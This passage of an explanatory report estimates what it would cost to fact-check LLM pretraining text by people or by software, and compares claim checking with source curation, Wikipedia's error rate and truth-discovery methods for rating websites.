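| Min and colleagues | biographies, against Wikipedia | 15 seconds |
| *CoVERT* | COVID-19 tweets, by web search | 2 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | chatbot answers, with evidence supplied | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Niwa and colleagues | answers about misinformation, with pages supplied | 3 minutes |

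The slower projects took roughly ten times as long per claim as Min and colleagues did. But the estimate for the corpus rises only about fourfold, because Wang and colleagues' answers had fewer claims per word, perhaps one for every 14 words instead of one for every four.

Some political claims would take longer still. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) describes paying freelancers $1.75 per claim, or about $30 an hour, to write the questions that a fact-checker would need to answer. At that rate, each claim takes about three and a half minutes of work before anyone starts checking it.

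### The estimates together

Each row below changes one assumption in the original estimate and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $320 billion | 11 billion |
| Half the text needs no checking | $160 billion | 6 billion |
| Each claim appears ten times, checked once | $32 billion | 1 billion |
| Three people check every claim | $960 billion | 33 billion |
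| Experts at $111 an hour | $1.2 trillion | 11 billion |
| Topics as hard as in *Factcheck-Bench* | $1.2 trillion | 42 billion |

Many of these changes would apply at once. If a developer could skip half the text and check each repeated claim only once, but needed three people per claim and had to deal with harder topics, the total would be about $180 billion and 6 billion hours. This is near the original estimate because the savings and extra costs roughly cancel out. The repetition rate is the least certain number, and it could easily change the total by a factor of five in either direction. Only very favourable assumptions would bring the bill down to a few billion dollars.

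### Is checking more expensive than writing?

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They argue that developers should compensate the writers, and they kept their estimate low so that this conclusion wouldn't depend on generous assumptions. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the data would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

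On the same assumptions, writing 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 billion hours and cost $24 billion. Checking them at the biography rate would cost 13 times as much. At that rate, checking GPT-4's training data would cost about 4,000 times as much as its training run.

Most of the cost gap between writing and checking comes from wages, however, because the checkers' $29 an hour is about 7.5 times the writers' $3.85. Checking takes only 1.8 times as long as typing. If the checkers also earned $3.85 an hour, checking would cost $43 billion, though few experienced fact-checkers seem likely to work at that rate.

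Carefully researched text, by contrast, costs far more to produce than to check. Kandpal and Raffel's method values the Encyclopaedia Britannica's 40 million words at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing, or 80 cents a word. Checking a biography costs about 3 cents a word, and at that rate a publisher could have the whole encyclopedia checked for about $1.1 million. Checking the whole web is expensive mainly because it is so large and because people wrote most of it far more quickly than an encyclopedia.

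### What a labelled sample could do

With $10 million, a developer could have 2.5 million passages checked at $4 each, or 0.003 percent of the corpus. This would be plenty for estimating how much of the corpus is false. For a random sample of n claims, of which a share p is false, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 1 percent of claims are false, a sample of 38,000 claims gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. At Niwa and colleagues' price of $7.50 a claim, checking the sample would cost $285,000. The claims should come from different pages, since errors cluster within pages.

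Labelling errors are a bigger problem than sample size. A labeller who is wrong 7 percent of the time would mark 7.9 percent of these claims as false instead of 1 percent. The developer could correct for this with

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

where q is the share marked false and e is the labeller's error rate. But the result is very sensitive to e. If the developer thinks the error rate is 6 percent when it is really 7, the corrected estimate comes out at 2.1 percent, twice the true value. Checking more claims wouldn't help, so it would be better to spend the money on careful labels for a smaller sample.

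A sample is much less useful for labelling the rest of the corpus, because facts don't generalise the way toxic language does. Knowing that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia doesn't help anyone work out whether Walter Burley Griffin was English. A partly labelled corpus like the one Trott proposed could teach a model that certain websites, writing styles or kinds of claim are often unreliable, but the model would still need another way to learn whether a particular claim is true.

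Developers could also concentrate on the smaller datasets used after pretraining. Checking Olmo 3's 45 billion tokens of this data by hand would still cost about $960 million at the biography rate and take 33 million hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 17,000 people. The richest developers could afford this, but they would have to pay again to check any new data.

Human labels are much better value for testing automatic checkers than for checking the corpus itself. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models on their 1,913 claims and found that all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details. They could make this comparison because their annotators had also marked how important each claim was, and the $14,632 covered that work.

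## Can software check the corpus more cheaply?

At 2025 prices, software could check 15 trillion tokens for roughly $1 billion to $28 billion, compared with about $320 billion for people. Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. False claims are probably a small minority of the claims in most text, so a checker that is right 90 percent of the time could still put most of its "false" labels on true claims.

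### How a checker works

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of their procedure, called FActScore, which many later checkers extend. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it with freely available models and described each step in *OpenFActScore*.

The software first splits a page into sentences. It then prompts a language model to list the atomic claims in each sentence, giving it an example that people have already split.

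Each claim then has to make sense by itself. FActScore has no step for this, so it may have to check a claim like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without any indication of which film is meant. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker from 2024, uses a language model to rewrite every claim so that it names its subject.

The next step is to search for evidence. FActScore retrieves the five most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia. SAFE instead writes five Google queries per claim by default and uses the top three results of each.

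Finally, a language model judges the claim. FActScore's prompt contains the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the software records whichever word appears first in the reply. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on both the evidence in the prompt and how it is organised, and that models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt.

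Results can vary widely with the choice of judge. Lage and Ostermann gave four open models the claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had already labelled. The annotators had accepted 58 percent of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. Gemma accepted 60 percent, Llama 3.1 57 percent, Qwen 50 percent and Olmo 78 percent. Even Gemma and Llama, whose totals were close to the annotators', may have accepted different claims, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out.

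The finished checker ranked ten language models in almost exactly the same order as the original FActScore, but it scored GPT-4 at 50 percent, while two versions of the original scored it at 73 and 60 percent. That is good enough for ranking chatbots, but labelling a corpus requires getting each individual claim right.

### What checkers cost

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three checkers on 786 atomic claims from 18 biographies written by language models. Three university students with full internet access labelled every claim, and their majority vote counted as the right answer. One checker, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), was the team's own. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and, only if it finds no support there, runs a single Google query for that claim.

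| Checker | Agreement with people | Price per biography | Minutes per biography | Cost for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.021 | 0.67 | $1.2 billion |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.493 | 28.7 | $28 billion |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.067 | 7.2 | $3.8 billion |

The last column needs an assumption about length. The biographies had about 44 claims each, and at one claim for every 4.5 words, as in Min and colleagues' data, that makes about 200 words. BAFE then costs a thirtieth of a cent per word, SAFE a quarter of a cent and FActScore a hundredth. People cost about 3 cents. For BAFE, the whole corpus comes to

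cost = (11.25 trillion words ÷ 200) × $0.067 ≈ $3.8 billion

If the web has only one claim per 14 words, as the chatbot answers that Wang and colleagues checked did, the cost of using BAFE falls to about $1.2 billion.

These prices cover OpenAI's models and a service that sells Google results. BAFE also uses a Llama model for the Wikipedia step, and the total seems to leave out the hardware to run it. The times are for checking biographies one at a time. To finish the corpus in a year, a developer would need about 770,000 copies of BAFE or three million copies of SAFE running continuously. With either tool, a search company would also have to agree to answer trillions of queries.

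SAFE beat FActScore mainly because a single Wikipedia page leaves a lot out. The page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected a true claim that the film's own page supports. SAFE searches much more widely, but it reads only the short extracts that Google displays. It misread an extract listing "75 wins & 50 nominations" for the film *City of God* as meaning 50 Academy Award nominations, and rejected the correct number, four. Its five searches didn't help because they kept returning the same extract.

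The comparison is small and covers only biographies, and BAFE's lead over SAFE is about 38 claims. BAFE also treats every statement as checkable, so it counts a claim as an error if it finds no support on Wikipedia or Google. It would therefore label the claim that the travel blogger moved to Canberra in 2016 "false", when "undecided" would be right.

### Fewer searches and smaller models

Software that checks each claim separately wastes a lot of effort, since forty claims about one person mostly lead to the same few pages. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 24 to 67 percent of the links such software retrieved for an answer were repeats.

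EAVer, a software checker, groups the claims in an answer by subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group, writes a short summary and uses that to label every claim in the group. EAVer runs on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

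Zheng and colleagues compared it with several other checkers. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, FIRE keeps searching until it can label the claim, and VeriFastScore searches sentence by sentence and then labels all the claims together. The last column below comes from a human-annotated test.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
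| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |

If SAFE made its usual five searches per claim, the answers had about 21 claims each, and EAVer made about one search for every seven claims. At that rate, EAVer would need about 370 billion searches to check the corpus's roughly 2.5 trillion claims, compared with 12.5 trillion for SAFE. Even if searching accounted for SAFE's whole price, each search would cost 0.23 cents, and EAVer's searches would cost about $830 million, plus the cost of running the model.

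Other projects have cut costs. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which skips the search when its confidence is already high and otherwise reads longer chunks of documents than Google's extracts. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a checker built on a model with only four billion parameters. It plans its queries, summarises the pages it finds and searches again before giving a verdict. It correctly labelled 76.4 percent of the claims in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, beating earlier systems built on GPT-4o and on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A good procedure can therefore make up for a small model, though the checker still got almost a quarter of the claims wrong.

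### Why most "false" labels could be wrong

When false claims are rare, many of the claims that software labels false are actually true, as with the human labeller with a 7 percent error rate. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in a corpus are false, and a checker is right 90 percent of the time on true and false claims alike. Out of 10,000 claims, 500 are false and 9,500 are true. The checker correctly labels 450 of the false claims, but it also labels 950 true ones as false. Only 450 of its 1,400 "false" labels are right, or 32 percent.

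In general, the share of "false" labels that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − t))

where p is the share of claims that are false, s is the share of false claims that the checker catches, and t is the share of true claims that it accepts. When false claims are rare, t matters most.

| False claims caught | True claims accepted | Right "false" labels | Wrong "false" labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
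| 90% | 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 90% | 98% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 64% | 98% | 320 | 190 | 63% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 450 | 48 | 90% |

Good checkers may accept more than 90 percent of true claims, at least on easy topics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also ran BAFE on GPT-4o's 100-word descriptions of subjects such as the Hendra virus, and it rejected 1.9 percent of the claims. Even if all those rejections were mistakes, it wrongly rejected only about 2 percent of the true claims. However, a checker can also get a low rejection rate by accepting too many unsupported claims. EAVer missed 36 percent of the unsupported claims in the annotated test, the rate in the table's third row.

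How much these mistakes matter depends on what the developer does with the labels. Deleting every claim that the 90 percent checker marks false would leave 50 false claims among 8,600, cutting the share of false claims from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. But it would also delete a tenth of the true claims. These would probably be mostly facts that the corpus mentions only once or twice, because checkers have the most trouble finding support for claims about obscure subjects. Tagging would keep those facts in the corpus but label them false.

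The same checker would be far more useful on unreliable pages. On a forum where half of the claims are false, 90 percent of its "false" labels would be right, compared with about 8 percent on pages where only 1 percent of claims are false.

Rechecking the claims marked false would help here too. If a second checker were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 500 claims would still be marked false, and 405 of those labels (81 percent) would be right. BAFE does something like this when it uses Google to recheck claims that failed on Wikipedia. But two checkers that use the same search engine, or judges with similar training, would often make the same mistakes. People could do the rechecking instead, but having them check the 14 percent of the corpus's claims marked false would cost about $45 billion at the rate for biographies.

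### Checking the web against the web

A checker that labels web text usually takes its evidence from the web too, and the model that judges the text was trained on much the same pages. The checker can therefore miss an error that is common online.

In the simplest case, the software checks a page against itself. A search for "Walter Burley Griffin was an English architect" may return the blog that the developer wants to check, or ten other blogs that copied it. Unless the software recognises the copies, it will treat one person's mistake as confirmed by ten sources.

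The judge's memory has a similar weakness, because next-token prediction makes common statements more probable whether or not they are true. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without search accepted about 90 percent of unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, accepted 42 percent on the annotated test and 69 percent on another. Some of these claims may have been true but hard to find evidence for, so the real error rates could be lower. Still, the results are a reason for caution about checkers that skip the search when the model's confidence is high.

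Circular checking can still correct some errors. If Canberra appears as Australia's capital on seventy pages and Sydney on thirty, a checker that follows the majority will correct the thirty. It fails when most pages repeat the same misconception, and it can do little about a claim that appears on only one page, because there is nothing to compare it with. Mistakes could also last for generations of models, because a developer who trains a model on checked text and then uses that model as the next checker will pass on some of the old checker's errors.

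Ordinary accuracy tests can miss all this. The students who labelled claims for Zhao, Liu and colleagues looked them up online. If websites give the wrong birthday for an actor, the students and BAFE will probably both mark the wrong date as true, and the comparison will count that as agreement.

The best remedy is evidence from outside the pages being checked. A company register can confirm who ran a firm, and a program can redo a calculation. NVIDIA could check its generated answers about federal regulations because it had the regulations. A developer that has to rely on the web can at least remove the page being checked and its near-copies from the search results, and require two sources that didn't get the claim from each other.

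Wikipedia is a useful reference even when it is also in the training corpus, because its editors can correct an article from a book or a court record, adding information that counting web pages could not supply. The judge still has to use the reference instead of its memory. A developer could test this by altering passages, for example to call Griffin Norwegian, and checking whether the verdict changes.

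But stricter references cover fewer claims, and BAFE improved on FActScore partly by allowing sources from the rest of the web. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest adding journal articles for specialised topics. No reference will cover most of what people write about their own lives, so a checker that avoids circularity has to leave a lot of text undecided.

### Marking facts across a whole corpus

Two related projects have used software to mark facts throughout pretraining text, which shows that claim-by-claim annotation is possible at scale. Both wanted to build models that look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. Running a large model over all the text would have cost too much, so each project used a large model to annotate a small sample, then trained small models to imitate it.

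Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) called their version LMLM in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. GPT-4o annotated about 2,000 passages, writing each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. A second model helped to filter out badly formed or unpredictable annotations. The team trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the remaining annotations, then used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, producing a database of 54.6 million facts. They excluded the values returned by the database from the pretraining loss, so training did little to make the new model memorise them.

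*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ordinary web pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro first annotated 60,000 documents, three quarters of them from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Two small models then annotated Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which together gave about 2.2 billion facts. One model marks the words that state a fact, and the other writes a question that those words answer. The first model can only mark words already on the page, so it can't invent any.

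That is only 0.6 percent of 15 trillion tokens, but the annotations give another estimate of how many claims a corpus contains. The annotators marked about one fact for every 46 tokens of web text. At that density, the full corpus would have about 330 billion facts, far fewer than the 2.5 trillion claims estimated from biographies. Checking all 330 billion at BAFE's price per claim would cost about $500 million. The annotators may have left out some claims that FActScore would have counted separately, so this estimate is probably near the low end.

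The small annotators are good at finding facts. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade 790 annotations on 25 Wikipedia articles. It judged that 89 percent of the annotations identified a real fact that the annotators hadn't already marked, and that the annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts. The question, the marked words and the rephrased answer were all correct in 76 percent of cases.

**Neither project checks whether the facts are true.** A "real fact" here means a piece of factual information, and the grading had no category for wrong information. In the travel blog, a perfect annotator would mark the wrong answer "English" for "What was Walter Burley Griffin's nationality?" and put it in the database, where the model would later find it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues warn that noise in their database can lead to errors. In one of their samples, the model looked up the year the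 footballer Ko Itakura joined a club and got the club's name instead.

The databases made small models more accurate. Feldman and colleagues trained two models with 360 million parameters on the same text, using their method for only one of them. When they tested the models on biographies, using a database built from Wikipedia, 33 percent of claims were supported with the method and 12 percent without it.

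This kind of annotation could be very useful if combined with a real checker. Marking the words and writing their questions already completes most of the splitting and rewriting, so a developer could look up each question in an independent reference and compare the answer with the page. If a thousand pages answer the same question, one lookup might be enough for all of them, and the developer could see which pages disagree before looking anything up. The database also makes corrections easier, because a developer can edit or delete an entry without retraining the model.

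A small model could be trained in the same way to label text as true or false, using a sample that a large model had already labelled. This wouldn't work as well, because the evidence for a claim usually isn't on the same page.

EAVer's training avoids this by teaching the small model how to check claims. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 claims with their correct labels and had it write worked examples, with live searches, summaries of the evidence and verdicts. Qwen3-8B then trained on 1,447 of these examples without being given the labels in advance. On the annotated test, the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 90 percent to 36 percent. But unlike the fact-finding models, it has to keep searching when a claim remains uncertain, so it would be slower and more expensive to run over a whole corpus.

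## Can choosing good sources replace checking claims?

Choosing good sources costs tens of thousands of times less than checking claims, and it probably removes a lot of false text. But it puts one label on a whole page or website, so it keeps the errors in good sources and throws away the true statements in bad ones.

### How a quality classifier chooses pages

The usual tool is a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that a developer can drop the low scorers. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built one. They started with 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive. Simple rules removed adult sites, pages in other languages and badly formatted text, and another step removed near-copies within each snapshot. This left FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They then cut it down to an educational version,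 FineWeb-Edu, in four steps:

1. Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The team trained a classifier on 410,000 of those scores. An existing small model turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression learned to predict Llama's score from them.
3. The classifier scored every page in FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.
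4. The team kept the pages with a rounded score of 3 or more. They came to 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9 percent of the text.

If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, step 3 cost about $18,000. Checking the same amount of text with FActScore, the cheapest of the checkers compared earlier, would cost $1.2 billion. The classifier is cheap partly because the large model reads only a small sample. *LittleLearner* (2026) also trained classifiers on a sample, to sort FineWeb-Edu by school level, and estimates that labelling the whole dataset directly with a language model would have cost about $46 million.

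According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as a minimum of 3. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and results on other tests. At that threshold, the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent on 50,000 pages left out of its training. F1 combines the share of chosen pages that were right with the share of right pages that were chosen. A page counted as right if Llama had also given it at least 3, so the test did not check the scores against facts about the world.

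Models trained on the chosen pages did better on tests of knowledge. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. This is good evidence that the filter is useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen pages are more accurate. They contain far more school science per token, which would raise the scores even if both sets of pages had the same error rate.

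### What the scores measure

In their published instructions, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama to give a page points for covering educational topics, being suitable for schools, introducing key concepts, having a clear structure, and being easy to follow. None of these criteria depends on whether the page is correct. Llama may have marked down some obvious errors anyway, but a clearly structured geography lesson that named Sydney as Australia's capital could meet all five.

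Other classifiers learn from a collection the developer already trusts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general method, which is to train a model to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, score all the web pages, and keep the top fraction. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and WebText. WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes), so Reddit users unknowingly supplied some of the quality labels. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that this method favours whichever parts of the trusted collection are least like ordinary web text. An encyclopedia differs from the average web page in many ways that are easier to detect than accuracy, such as tone and layout.

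A developer can select pages for accuracy directly. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a classifier with four billion parameters that scores pages for "Factual Accuracy" and for how engaging and well structured they are as lessons. The project ran it on 322 million pages from a version of FineWeb-Edu and kept the 16 percent that were above the median on all three scores. If the scores were unrelated, 12.5 percent would have passed, so they overlap only a little, and the accuracy score may well measure something the other two don't. But the median is a relative standard, so half the pages will always be above it, however many errors they contain.

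The accuracy score is also based on the page alone, like the grades for technical correctness in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Those grades were cheap too. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that assigning them and the other labels to 24 trillion tokens took about 90,000 hours on AMD's MI300X chips, which would cost about $270,000 at the same assumed $3 an hour. A classifier of this kind can learn that pages about miracle cures tend to be wrong, but it can easily miss a single wrong date.

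Filtering for school-like text also removes ordinary knowledge. The FineWeb-Edu classifier favoured text about history and education, and cut down on text about business, entertainment and travel. It might therefore have dropped the Canberra travel blog, removing the false claim that Walter Burley Griffin was English along with four true claims. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowered perplexity from 12.2 to 10.2 on a set of research papers, but raised it from 24 to 30 on Reddit posts and from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English.

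### Does training on Wikipedia make a model more factual?

A developer could take curation much further by training only on an encyclopedia, at least for the last part of pretraining. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried this with a model of 1.3 billion parameters in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They had the model continue sentences from a fact-checking dataset, then used software to compare the continuations with Wikipedia. The software measured the share of named details (people, places, dates and so on) that didn't appear in the relevant article, and the share of continuations that followed logically from a sentence in the article.

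| Further training | Names not in the article | Continuations that follow from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia with topic prefixes | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, ignoring the loss on the first half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Further training on Wikipedia alone did not help, possibly because Wikipedia was already in the pretraining corpus.

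The topic prefix is the article's title, which the team put in front of every sentence. Developers usually cut documents into chunks for training, and a chunk from the middle of an article may contain "He previously served as a U.S. senator" without naming him. A model can then attach the fact to the wrong person. The prefix prevents this and reduced the errors by about a third.

The method in the last row assumes that errors tend to occur later in a sentence. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still become a true sentence, but the next few words determine whether it does. Training only on the second half of each sentence focuses learning on those words.

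With both changes, the small model got names wrong slightly less often than an unmodified model with 530 billion parameters (31.6 percent against 33.3 percent). The same training lowered the large model's error rate to 18.3 percent. Choosing words less randomly lowered it further, to 14.5 percent, but also made the model's writing much less varied.

The measures are crude, since a true statement that mentions someone outside the article counts as an error. They correlated fairly well with one expert annotator's judgements (0.81 and −0.77), but much less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (0.47 and −0.46). The models are also old. Still, the results are a useful warning about curation, because the same true text had very different effects depending on how Lee and colleagues presented it. Some of a model's errors come from mixing up true statements, and removing false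 ones from the corpus wouldn't fix those.

### How many errors are there in Wikipedia?

Curated sources also contain mistakes. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) checked 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia for contradictions with other content in it. Software flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, a rate of 3.3 percent (99 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 percent).

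This figure isn't quite an error rate, because when two articles disagree, the fact in the sample may be the correct one. If the sampled fact is wrong in half of these cases, about 1.6 percent of Wikipedia's facts are wrong and contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. The true error rate could easily be higher, because there must be other errors that no article contradicts, and the software may have missed some contradictions.

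FineWeb-Edu would contain about 220 billion claims if it had one for every 4.5 words. Even at an error rate of 1.6 percent, the optimistic estimate for Wikipedia, about 3.5 billion of them would be false.

The contradictions also affect checkers that use Wikipedia as their reference. FEVEROUS is a dataset of claims that people labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia. For 7.3 percent of its "supported" claims, the label depends on which article the checker uses as evidence.

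Wikipedia, however, is small enough to check properly. The study's extrapolation implies that it contains roughly 2.4 billion facts. Software could check them all for less than $4 million at BAFE's price per claim, and people could do it for about $290 million at the biography rate of 12 cents per claim. Both would need evidence from outside Wikipedia, which would probably make checking slower and more expensive. A developer who wants a corpus with very few errors could therefore choose good sources first and then check them. That corpus would be tiny by pretraining standards, and discarding the rest of the web has its own drawbacks for training.

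### Do models already side with reliable publishers?

A model might learn which sources to believe without any curation, because reliable and unreliable sources write differently. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested this with FactCheckQA, a set of 20,871 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. They took claims only from publishers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses publishers yearly for fairness and for openness about sources and funding. They removed claims that make no sense on their own, such as descriptions of a video. Of the remaining claims, 60 percent were false, 8 percent were true, and 32 percent had a verdict in between.

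Bashlovkina and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They gave the model each claim, along with the date of the fact-check and the publisher's country, and asked whether the claim was true, yes or no. One claim was an Indian rumour that scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid. Because most of the claims are false, a model could get 88 percent right by always answering no. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and on false claims, on which such a model would score 0.5.

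| PaLM 2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| S | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| L | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The smallest model rejected nearly every claim. The larger ones agreed with the fact-checkers much more often, but L improved on S only by accepting more true claims, and both accepted 23 percent of the false ones. Adding Google search results to the question raised the S model's balanced accuracy only from 0.72 to 0.74.

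The wording of the request mattered more. When Bashlovkina and colleagues asked the S model to write short articles about false claims, it went along with 90 percent of them. The model could correctly name the capitals of 190 countries, but when they asked it to explain why some other city was the capital, such as Munich for Germany, it accepted the false premise 71 percent of the time.

So larger models pick up some of what reliable publishers think, without anyone marking those publishers as reliable. The test can't show how, because a model trained on the fact-check itself would get the same score as one that had learned which publishers are reliable. The results cover only claims in English and a single family of models, all from 2023.

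### Estimating reliability without labels

A developer who doesn't want to rely on certified publishers can estimate each website's accuracy from the facts on it. Judging a site requires knowing which facts are true, so the developer estimates both by alternating between two steps. The developer rates facts from accurate sites as more likely to be true, then gives a higher accuracy to sites whose facts are likely to be true, and repeats.

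Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example with the employers of five computer scientists. Here are the first three of their sources, presented as websites:

| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
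| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | University of Washington |

Site 1 is right about every researcher, but the method isn't given that information. A majority vote finds the right answer for four researchers but can't settle on one for Carey, because each site gives a different answer.

Let a be a site's estimated accuracy and n the number of wrong answers that a site could give. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the product of

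n × a / (1 − a)

over all the sites that give it. An answer that no site gives has a score of 1. The probability that an answer is true is its score divided by the total for all possible answers. A site's new accuracy is then the average probability of the answers it gave.

If n is 5 and every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, each site contributes a factor of 20. For Carey, the three answers score 20 each and the other three possible employers score 1 each, so UC Irvine gets 20/63, or 32 percent. But Site 1 agrees with the majority more often than the others, so its accuracy goes up.

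| Round | Probability that Carey is at UC Irvine | Accuracy of Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The true accuracies are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimates are close after three rounds, without any labels. The method worked because the sites made different mistakes, so agreement between them suggested that a claim was true.

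### When sites copy each other

If two more sites copy Site 3, the errors can win the vote. Site 4 copies it exactly, and Site 5 copies it with a mistake about Stonebraker. The wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy then have three votes each, so a majority vote gets all three researchers wrong.

Alternating between the two steps makes this worse. After one round from the same starting point, Site 3 has an estimated accuracy of 0.98, even though it is wrong about three researchers out of five. Site 1, which is right about everyone, is down to 0.42. Later rounds would lower Site 1's estimate further.

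Shared mistakes can reveal the copying. Each question has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sites will often give the same true answer but rarely the same false one. If two sites are each wrong 60 percent of the time and choose randomly among five wrong answers, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.6 / 5, or 7.2 percent. Sites 3 and 4 give the same wrong answer three times, which would happen by chance about once in 2,700 cases. Sites 1 and 2 also agree on three researchers, but all three answers are true, so their agreement is only weak evidence of copying.

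Finding shared mistakes is also circular, because a method that has already treated the copied answers as true won't detect any mistakes in them. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava therefore check for copying from the first round onward, and count a copied answer as only a fraction of a vote.

They tried this on author listings for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 of the books, they compared the results with the names on the covers.

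| Method | Author lists right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Accounting for accuracy | 79 |
| Accounting for copying | 83 |
| Accounting for both | 87 |

Copying mattered more than accuracy in this test. A vote among the ten most copied bookstores alone was right for only 58 percent of the books. A developer who treats popularity as a sign of reliability could likewise choose inaccurate sources.

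*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this way of detecting copies doesn't work when sites copy from a good source, since they share few mistakes. Such copying does less harm while the source is right, but the source's occasional errors will look as if many independent sites confirm them. Another weakness is that sites may copy indirectly, through other sites.

### Scoring millions of websites

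Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the alternating method to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from over two billion pages. Each fact had three parts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

The extraction programs introduced far more errors than the websites contained. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs, some much more reliable than others, extract "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times from these pages. Counting those results would make the two answers look equally likely and would attribute some of the programs' errors to the pages. So the team also estimated how reliable each program was and how likely each page was to contain the extracted fact.

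The method gave accuracy scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. About half of the websites scored above 0.8. The team then examined ten facts from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the websites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off-topic, or because the programs had extracted them incorrectly, not because the facts were false.

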